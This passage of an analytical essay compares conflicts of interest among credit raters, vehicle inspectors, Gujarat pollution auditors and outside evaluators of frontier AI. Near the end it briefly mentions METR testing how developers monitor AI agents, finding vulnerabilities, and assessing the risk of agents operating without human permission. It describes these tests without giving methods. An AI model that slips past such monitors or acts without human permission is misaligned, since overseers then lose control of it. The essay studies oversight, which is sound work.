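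Agencies gave better ratings to the issuers that brought them more business. With a typical increase in business, to roughly four times as much, the score improved by 41 percent, or about 0.04 percentage points, though an exact conversion from logarithms gives about 34 percent. The pattern held for all three agencies and was stronger for deals with many tranches. It was more than twice as strong in the boom years of 2004 to 2006 as in ordinary years.

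A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. On average, Moody's rated 33 percent of a deal's value below AAA. For the largest 5 percent of its clients, it rated only 25 percent below AAA, although the loans behind their deals were more often in arrears. AAA investors in those deals therefore had a smaller cushion against losses.

Of the evidence from these markets, these results come closest to directly measuring leniency toward repeat customers, but they don't prove that agencies knowingly did favors. An issuer may send more work to an agency because that agency's method suits its loans. Comparing agencies for the same issuer doesn't rule this out, and issuers shopping for ratings on complex deals would produce much the same pattern. The estimates are also relative, so they can't show whether small clients got accurate ratings. Of the 672 deals, 620 were European.

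Internal S&P documents make favoritism more plausible. Efing and Hau quote a US Justice Department complaint about a 2004 memo that gave staff who managed client relationships a role in discussions of rating criteria.

Some investors seem to have noticed the problem. Efing and Hau cite work by He, Qian and Strahan showing that buyers demanded higher yields on mortgage securities from large issuers. Confidence still collapsed when agencies downgraded thousands of structured securities in 2007 and 2008, some by as many as ten steps. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes another study, which found that structured products were Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008 and defaulted unusually often for their ratings. The products' complexity probably contributed, but it is a bad sign that Moody's most lucrative ratings were among its least accurate.

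### Emissions tests in New York

Car inspections avoid some of these complications because every car faces the same test and either passes or fails. New York State licenses private garages and dealers to run emissions tests and fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere between 2007 and 2010. Garages can still compete by being lenient. Most also repair cars, and a driver whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

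In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations to see whether stations with more rivals within 0.2 miles passed more cars. They controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for neighborhood and year.

Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. The overall pass rate was 93 percent, so if competition changed the results only of cars that should have failed, each rival led to about one in 80 of them passing. Bennett and colleagues estimate that the first rival had about three times the average effect.

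To check whether neighborhoods with many stations simply had better mechanics or cleaner cars, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 stations that appeared to inspect only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of the New York City Police Department. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby stations. Competition also had almost no effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

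The most revealing test compares older cars with newer ones, on which cheating was harder. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets the car's self-checks, and a car with too many incomplete self-checks fails. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete checks, while newer cars could have only one. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had essentially no effect on the newer ones. The comparison isn't perfect, because older cars are also more likely to have faults, but better repairs in areas with more competition would not easily explain the difference.

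Bennett and colleagues' estimates support a narrower claim than their conclusion that new stations lead a "race to the bottom." New stations responded more strongly to each rival, but with no rivals nearby, their pass rate was almost a point below that of established stations. On these figures, a new station would become more lenient than an established one only with five or more rivals nearby, and the average station had 1.6.

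### What happens when a monopoly ends

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, argue that the effects of competition in New York looked small because most drivers could already choose among several garages, so the damage had already happened. They studied Chile, where many towns have only one inspection company and the government decides when another may enter. Chilean stations can't repair cars or run any other business, so they can lose only inspection customers.

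The study covered inspections of cars at least ten years old in 13 local markets where the government allowed another company to open. After a rival arrived, the share of cars passing the emissions test at the existing stations rose from 90 to about 95 percent, which means these stations failed cars about half as often as before. The increase was largest where the existing company had been a monopoly, and additional rivals made less difference. Pass rates began to rise about six months before the new station opened, which suggests that companies were already trying to build a reputation for easy passes.

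The comparison tracks individual cars by license plate, so a change in which cars visited each station can't explain the result. But the estimates became smaller and noisier when Barahona and colleagues left out a control for each station's long-term trend. They also found about 20 percent more fine-particle pollution at air monitors in markets with a new competitor. That is a large increase to attribute to such a change in pass rates, even though cars over ten years old produce most of the fleet's emissions. Still, the increase makes it harder to argue that the monopolies had been failing clean cars.

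The inequality from the first section helps explain why a monopoly could be stricter here. A driver with only one station can't go elsewhere, so G, the future fees that leniency secures, is close to zero. The company could also lose its concession if the government catches it cheating. When a rival opens, G rises at once. The chance of exposure, q, may also fall if both companies cheat, because neither station's pass rate looks unusual. Chilean officials make unannounced visits every week, but in ten years the government ended only three concessions for issuing certificates without inspecting the cars.

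Barahona and colleagues recommend requiring companies to bid for the exclusive right to serve each market. They found little evidence that competition improved service. Inspections did take 26 percent less time, but that may only mean that inspectors were less thorough.

### When a rival improves the grades

The two entrants in the 2002 card experiment added information, and PSA did not appear to loosen its standard. The best explanation for the contrast with vehicle inspections is that card buyers choose which grades to trust, and they paid more for a strict BGS 9 than for a PSA 9. A card's owner gains little from an easy grade if buyers discount it. A driver needs only a valid certificate, and New York accepts a pass from any garage, lenient or strict, while the people who breathe the exhaust never see the certificate and can't reject it.

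Bonds fall in between, because investors read ratings and have their own money at stake, but many also have to follow rules based on ratings. Efing and Hau cite a count of at least 44 US Securities and Exchange Commission rules that used ratings in 2008. A pension fund that may buy only investment-grade bonds needs a bond to have that rating, even if the fund's managers doubt it. Investors who already own a bond also don't want it downgraded. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the remark that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends."

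Rules can also determine how much a new certifier is worth to an issuer. Until July 2005, a major bond index run by Lehman Brothers used the lower of the ratings from Moody's and S&P. A bond with BBB− from one and BB+ from the other therefore counted as junk. Lehman then added Fitch and began using the middle of the three ratings, so a BBB− from Fitch could move the same bond into investment grade. This gave Fitch an incentive to be especially generous near the investment-grade cutoff, but researchers cited by Becker and Milbourn did not find that it was.

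Fixed thresholds have a clearer effect on car inspections. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that the number of emissions readings dropped sharply just beyond the legal limit. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Card buyers also pay much more for a 10 than for a 9, so a threshold alone doesn't explain why competition harmed one market more than another. But the premium for a 10 depends on how much buyers trust the grade, and it will shrink if 10s become too easy to get. Under a legal threshold, a pass from a lenient certifier is worth the same as one from a strict certifier until a regulator changes the rule.

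How soon mistakes come to light also matters. An agency may rate a bond ten or twenty years before it matures, and most borrowers never default, so an inflated rating can go unnoticed for years. Becker and Milbourn contrast this with stock analysts, who make short-term forecasts and are paid indirectly by the investors who use the forecasts. Other researchers have found that competition improves analysts' work. Resubmitting a card can expose a doubtful grade within weeks, but the only evidence against the first grade is a second opinion.

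Competition has improved ratings in at least one market where the rated companies care about the result. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, cited by Becker and Milbourn, found that insurers' ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market that A.M. Best had dominated. That finding depends on a model of what each insurer's rating should have been, so it is less direct than evidence from defaults, but it still counts against a general rule that a second certifier lowers standards.

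Economic theory doesn't support a general rule either. A rival lowers L by reducing the profits a grader protects by being honest, but it also raises L by giving disappointed users an alternative. But in car inspections, the customers most likely to leave are those whose cars have just failed. Competition is therefore more likely to improve accuracy when the people who rely on the grades can reward accuracy than when only the people being graded can switch graders.

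### Ratings after 2008

After the crisis, the United States and the European Union increased their supervision of rating agencies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also told federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules, which should reduce the demand for a label that investors don't believe. Smaller rating agencies have since taken business from the big three in mortgage securities, so issuers have more agencies to choose from.

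*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings of national governments from 2000 to 2016. It finds that ratings from Moody's and S&P were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. DBRS seems to have used fairly lenient ratings to win business, so the larger agencies did not always copy a lenient rival. The study also finds that regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings for market share. However, government ratings are easier to check than those of complex mortgage deals because much of the relevant information is public.

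The reforms mostly left bond issuers free to choose and pay their rating agencies. For car inspections, Barahona and colleagues suggest keeping several stations but having the government assign each driver to one. Drivers who wanted a different station would have to trade places with someone else or pay a tax for switching, so lenient stations would attract fewer customers.

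## Pollution auditors in Gujarat whose clients no longer chose them

Assigning each driver to an inspection station is still a proposal, but economists have tested a similar rule on auditors who measure factory pollution in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year randomized trial they ran with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Half of the plants lost the power to choose and pay their auditors. Independent teams repeated some of the auditors' measurements so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution.

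### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant in the class the trial studied hired a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The firm measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke and sent its report to the plant and the board. Audit teams had to renew certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify a firm that filed false reports.

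Prices suggested that many auditors skipped the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. The board considered the reports too unreliable to act on and gave them only a cursory review. Dye manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the audits, partly because the board was ignoring them. The court refused and told the board not to leave the data unused, according to TaxGuru.

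### Four changes at once

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were small or medium-sized textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old system.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor it had to use. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Plants could no longer shop for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency brought auditors no business.

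Engineering colleges backchecked a random 20 percent of the auditors' plant readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within two weeks. Auditors knew about the backchecks but not which plants would get one. If each visit has an independent 20 percent chance of a backcheck, an auditor who fakes ten visits has only an 11 percent chance of avoiding any backcheck (0.8¹⁰). The colleges were licensed to audit only a more polluting class of plants, so they could not win clients from the auditors they checked. CAC lost that kind of independence when it began grading coins itself.

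In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the backchecks to put all pollutants on one scale. They averaged the water and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings all matched the backchecks scored zero. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

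The changes affect different parts of the inequality q × L > G. Random assignment and flat fees bring G, the future fees an auditor gains by being lenient, close to zero. Backchecks raise q, the chance of exposure. Accuracy pay raises L, the loss from exposure, because an auditor who falls from the top group to the bottom one loses a third of the fee.

### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, but backchecks found that 59 percent did.

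| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particles at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particles at 75–100% of the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants, falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The backcheck readings did not cluster as the auditors' readings did, so the clustering cannot be explained by plants cleaning up just enough to comply. Backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors trying to help a client would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so many had probably taken no measurements and written down a number that seemed safe.

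Some of the gap between the auditors' readings and the backchecks may be real, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day, whereas backchecks were unannounced. But this would not explain why auditors missed the very clean plants, or how they could charge less than the measurements cost.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules, which suggests that the drop in false reports did not happen just because better auditors joined the new system. The firms evidently knew how to report high pollution and did so more often when they had a reason to.

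Auditors still understated pollution under the new rules. Under the old system, their readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the backchecks, and the new rules removed nearly 70 percent of that gap. When each firm is compared with itself, the estimated reduction falls to about half of the gap and is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

### Whether plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, though the researchers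 had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, reports a 28 percent reduction.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. This is consistent with how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 percent of cases when its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70 percent when they found pollution above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. Truthful reports reduced pollution because the regulator was already willing to shut down the worst offenders.

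### Which changes mattered

The trial is strong evidence for the package as a whole, but it can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, and 30 plants per group is too few for useful estimates.

Accuracy pay seems to have made auditors more truthful. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its trend when accuracy pay began. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. The estimate assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. The evidence that backchecks made auditors more truthful is weaker. Near the end of the trial, when colleges began checking some plants under the old system too, audit firms that had recently had a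 backcheck reported more accurately at those plants.

Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have worked. Auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit under the new rules, but taking the measurements they had been skipping cost about 26,000. Without backchecks, an auditor could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings. Backchecks alone would have left plants free to hire whichever auditor was most willing to risk getting caught. Random assignment without a fixed fee might have let an auditor demand a bribe from a plant that couldn't go elsewhere. These arguments are plausible, but the trial did not test the measures separately.

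The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objects that the result was obvious and that the old system was a "straw-man," since some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small projects such as school buildings. The direction of the result was predictable, and the states' practice is evidence against the researchers' belief that audited parties hire their auditors in every such market. But few people could have guessed the size of the effect, or that the same firms would report so differently at different plants. The blogger also credits the study with creating the momentum to overcome resistance inside the board.

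### Who paid, and what Gujarat kept

The researchers raised the money for the central fund, so plants under the new rules didn't pay for their audits. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost society $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because their estimate of what plants spent on reducing pollution covers only the equipment, not the expense of running it.

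A permanent system needed another source of money. The board approved changes in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that helped fund the trial. The new scheme included random assignment, set fees and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL says that plants pay a fixed fee for their audits and that software chooses the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the board's staff can influence the match. A grant report on Grantome describes central payment of all audits, which is compatible with J-PAL's account if plants pay into a fund that then pays the auditors. None of these sources lists paying auditors for accuracy among the changes Gujarat adopted, although that part of the package has the strongest separate evidence of an effect.

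Random assignment lasted at least until 2020, when the board announced that it would again allot auditors "through randomization," according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020). The quality of the audits is more doubtful. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) reviewed audit reports from 26 industrial units for 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, found that auditors' smokestack readings did not match those from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. Only six reports gave the total amount of pollution a plant released, and five of those totals were wrong because of a mistake with units. The board did not raise the missing figures with the auditors, and the public could not see the reports.

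These findings show that random assignment can stay in place while the regulator gives the resulting audits little attention. They do not show that auditors returned to faking compliance, because CAG doesn't say how large the mismatches were or which way they went, and its sample included power stations and refineries, which are very different from the textile plants in the trial.

Other governments have copied parts of the reform. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) chooses auditors at random for medium-risk plants and exempts plants that submit audits from routine inspections. The exemption saves money but removes one of the few ways to catch a false report. India's national audit rules of 2025 call for random assignment, according to an extract on TaxTMI. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies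 can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines.

### Rotation and lost expertise

Gujarat's old system already limited a firm to three years of auditing the same plant, and auditors still falsified their reports. Rotation by itself does little about leniency if the client picks the replacement, because a plant that had to change firms could choose another lenient one.

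It may still help with a different problem, that auditors grow used to the places they visit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One large company conducted all of them, mostly to check whether suppliers met global brands' rules on things like child labor, wages and fire safety. The paper compared audits of the same factory over time and controlled for the number of earlier audits, since factories tend to fix problems after each one.

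Teams reported 4 percent fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before. An average audit found 6.5 violations, so the difference was only about 0.3. Better-trained teams reported slightly more violations, about one more when the best-trained member had taken seven more of the company's courses. More experienced teams also reported more, though each additional year made less difference. Based on the published estimates, a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the company would report roughly a fifth more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one.

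Replacing a familiar auditor therefore looks worthwhile if the newcomer is equally experienced, but not if the newcomer is a beginner. At around five years of service, losing one year of experience cancels most of the gain from switching to an unfamiliar auditor. A mixed team might combine both advantages, but the study can't test this because it counted a team as familiar if even one member had visited before.

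Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor has to do a lot of work to understand a client, as financial auditors do. An auditor could stay with a client for several years without becoming dependent on it, provided the client could neither choose the auditor nor end the assignment early.

Auditors also reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid instead of the brand. This effect is small compared with the misreporting in Gujarat, perhaps because the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that pays for an audit but can't choose the auditor has less power over the result. But the comparison is rough, because Short and colleagues counted reported violations and had no backchecks to show how many the auditors missed. They also didn't assign auditors or payers at random, although the company said it chose teams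 mainly by language and availability.

### What the trial relied on

Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of audit firms that could do the same work. More auditors volunteered for the new system than it could use, so the researchers could assign them by lottery without sending anyone unqualified. No single plant provided much of an auditor's income. A yearly lottery between only two qualified auditors would send the same one back to a client half the time. If there were only a few large clients, as in frontier AI, an auditor might still try to stay on good terms with all of them.

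A second team could also repeat the auditors' measurements. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but an auditor whose readings are consistently lower than these backchecks is probably not measuring honestly. Bond ratings are much harder to check this way, because a second analyst's opinion may be as uncertain as the first analyst's.

Finally, somebody has to keep paying for the second measurement and acting on it. According to CAG, the number of operating permits under Gujarat's main pollution laws more than tripled between 2008 and 2020, but the board's yearly samples rose by only a quarter, so it went from taking about two samples per permit to fewer than one. Duflo and colleagues also warn that over a longer period the backcheckers might begin to collude with the auditors.

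## How outside evaluators of AI models work now

Researchers can check some AI evaluations by repeating a public test on a model that anyone can use, much as a second team in Gujarat could go back and measure the same smokestack. They can check much less when an evaluator examines an unreleased model or a developer's internal safety practices, because the developer decides who gets access and what they see.

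### Private retries at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

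"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many versions of an unreleased model privately and publish only the score they preferred. A sample of the site's contests from January to March 2025 included 27 private versions from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. Reka, a startup, had one private version, and academic labs had none.

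To measure what a developer could gain from private retries, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model without telling the operators they were identical. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of this size is ordinary noise. But a developer with private retries can keep the higher score without improving the model, just as a collector can resubmit the same card and keep the best grade. If those margins are 95 percent ranges, the better of two identical entries will beat a single entry by about 6 points on average, and the best of 27 by about 22.

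Real versions of a model also score differently. Two versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. These experiments are better evidence than the paper's simulation, for which the paper gives inconsistent results: in one passage, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another, about 50 from testing 20.

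The site's operators objected that every developer was welcome to test models before release, and that the simulation treated the best version's lead as luck when that version might really be better. The second point is fair to raise against the simulation, but it doesn't apply to the test with identical copies. "Better" on this site also means better at pleasing its visitors. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test closely matched to the site rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. Votes cast after release can correct for luck but wouldn't remove an advantage gained through this kind of tailoring.

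Meta took tailoring as far as entering a version of Llama 4 that it did not release for download. This experimental version, tuned for conversation, ranked near the top in April 2025. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they promised to update their rules. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter changes, including publishing every score permanently and limiting developers to perhaps three private versions at a time.

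Large developers received other advantages too. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 percent of a day's contests, while Reka's models never exceeded 3.3 percent. Contests give developers examples of what users ask and prefer. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of this data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared about 30 percent. The operators also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without notice, but listed only 47 as retired.

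This is direct evidence that AI developers shop for grades and that large developers get better treatment. It doesn't show that the grading is lenient, because visitors vote without knowing which model wrote which answer. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competing developer that began the study after noticing that the site showed its model less often than others. They disclosed this, and the site's operators could check the counts against their own records. The group behind the site has since become a company that sells evaluation services to AI developers, which gives it a financial reason to keep them happy.

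### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

Models can't raise their scores on a math exam with definite answers by pleasing voters, but someone has to pay for writing the exam. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, created FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, with money from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and has the questions and solutions for all but 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement.

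A developer that has the answers could train a model on them. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of its o1 or o3 models. When the arrangement drew criticism in January 2025, Epoch AI was still preparing the 50 hidden problems, so it could not yet vouch for the o3 score OpenAI had announced.

The hidden problems work like a backcheck. If a model does much better on the problems its developer has seen than on equally hard ones it hasn't, the developer probably used the answers. But 50 problems is a small sample. If a model's true solve rate is 40 percent in both groups, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 15 percentage points. The check would catch a model that had memorized most of the answers, but might miss one with a smaller unfair advantage.

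Epoch AI doesn't seem to depend on OpenAI for its survival. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million in grants since 2022 from one philanthropic organization, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI has also worked for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and editorial independence is one of its criteria for choosing partners. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which gives it a small interest in good news about AI generally but would not give it a reason to favor OpenAI over its competitors.

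In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath. It fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42 percent of the original set, according to systems-analysis.ru. Scores rose, but the models' rankings stayed about the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which cites Epoch AI's posts.

Epoch AI lists this audit among its engagements with OpenAI, so a developer was involved in a review that raised everyone's scores. If the corrections had favored OpenAI, its models should have moved up the rankings. The number of errors is a bigger worry than OpenAI's involvement, because for more than a year outsiders compared models on an exam with many faulty questions. The old scores were mistaken, so the rise is not grade inflation. Epoch AI rescored a selection of earlier models so that readers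 could compare them with newer ones on the same exam.

### Scores from different setups

Comparisons between models are less reliable when only the new model takes the new version of a test. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, discusses developers who change the setup of a benchmark (a standard test) between model releases. The setup includes the instructions, the tools a model can use, how much time and how many tries it gets, and which problems count toward its score.

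Suppose a developer's old model solved 50 percent of a test's problems without being able to run code, and its new model solves 65 percent when it can run code. The announcement shows a gain of 15 points. If the old model would have solved 62 percent when able to run code, the real improvement is only 3 points.

Developers can have good reasons to change a test's setup. New models may use tools that older ones couldn't, and a test without those tools would understate what the new models can do. That mistake is dangerous in safety testing. The direction of a developer's bias also depends on the test. A developer usually wants a high score in mathematics, but may prefer a low one on a test of whether its model can help build a weapon, where giving the model less time or fewer tools would make it look safer.

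Retesting the old model under the new setup would separate the two effects, just as regrading old coins can show whether a coin grader's standard has drifted. No published study seems to have done this to check outside AI evaluators' standards. These evaluators have the opportunity to inflate grades, but it hasn't yet been established that they do.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun with METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. According to a Ukrainian news report by Dmytro Sizov (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages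 its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

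In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users or secretly pursue goals of their own; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

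In a pilot in February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could begin operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company shared its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and other non-public information, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models, at taxpayers' expense. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it gave outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. The testers included METR, Apollo Research and both government institutes. OpenAI reports their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it writes and publishes about new models.

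| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | What the evaluator sees | What the developer can redact or delay | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | About what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Information in agreed categories | Its findings and its opinion of the redactions |
| METR's pilot with four developers | METR's donors | METR, if the developer agrees | Top internal models and other non-public information | Any non-public information about itself | A joint report, without the developers' approval |
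| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Donors for METR; OpenAI has offered to pay its assessors | OpenAI | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Confidential information; it can also ask for delays | Their own findings |
| British and US government institutes | Taxpayers | The government, if the developer agrees | Versions before release | What goes into its system card | Findings, sometimes through the system card |

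Developers don't pay METR, so its arrangements aren't fully client-pays, but they still choose METR or at least have to agree to its work. In Gujarat, plants under the new rules could no longer choose or pay their auditors.

### What METR left out

METR has been unusually candid about this dependence, writing that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the pilot without public notice, so readers could not have known if another company had joined, disliked the findings and left.

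METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR gives this as an example of how its relationships affected the report, which suggests that it would have published more about a company it didn't need, though a careful evaluator might leave out such claims about anyone.

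This is direct evidence that an evaluator's wish to keep working with developers shapes what it reports, but it doesn't show that METR softened a conclusion about risk. METR says it stands by its conclusions, and it disclosed the pressure, which a certifier trying to hide favors would be unlikely to do.

Several of METR's findings are also evidence against general leniency. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a speedup of more than two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and publicly suggested that "roughly two" would have been more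 informative than "less than two." The numerical difference is small, but an evaluator trying to please Anthropic would not have raised it.

METR has also reported new vulnerabilities in both companies' defenses. Its *Updates* lists the two tests that found them: a three-week test of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, published in March 2026, and a similar test of OpenAI's systems, published in October. These results show that METR can criticize the companies it works with, though the public can't tell how many criticisms it leaves out.

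Developers can sometimes respond to a review before its final version comes out. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, then updated its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make. This resembles resubmitting a collectible for grading, except that METR published both reviews and explained the changes between them, so Anthropic could not show only the second one.

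### Deeper access and missing evidence

Readers still have to trust METR when a developer removes the evidence behind its conclusions. OpenAI's review of METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 led to fairly minor cuts. Sato, a METR staff member, said the cuts were details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.

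The cuts were much larger in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

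Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since competitors would want methods that make research faster. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might interpret the evidence differently but can't examine it, whereas someone buying a graded card can still see the card through its plastic case. Deeper access probably gave METR a more accurate picture but left the public less able to check it.

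### Dependence without a fee

METR's *Why donate?* says that METR relies on a wide range of independent donors and cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. An evaluator with that much money can survive losing a client, but it can't replace the lost access, since no other company can show it Anthropic's unreleased models.

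Free computing credits can create a milder dependence. Testing advanced models can be expensive, and METR has used credits from AI companies in the past. If a developer stopped providing them, METR could now probably pay for the computing itself, but a small evaluator might have to drop the test.

With GPT-4, OpenAI began supporting outside evaluations of its models before release, and it has said that its payments to assessors never depend on the results. That rules out the simplest kind of bribe, but assessors still have an incentive to please OpenAI because it can give the next contract to someone else.

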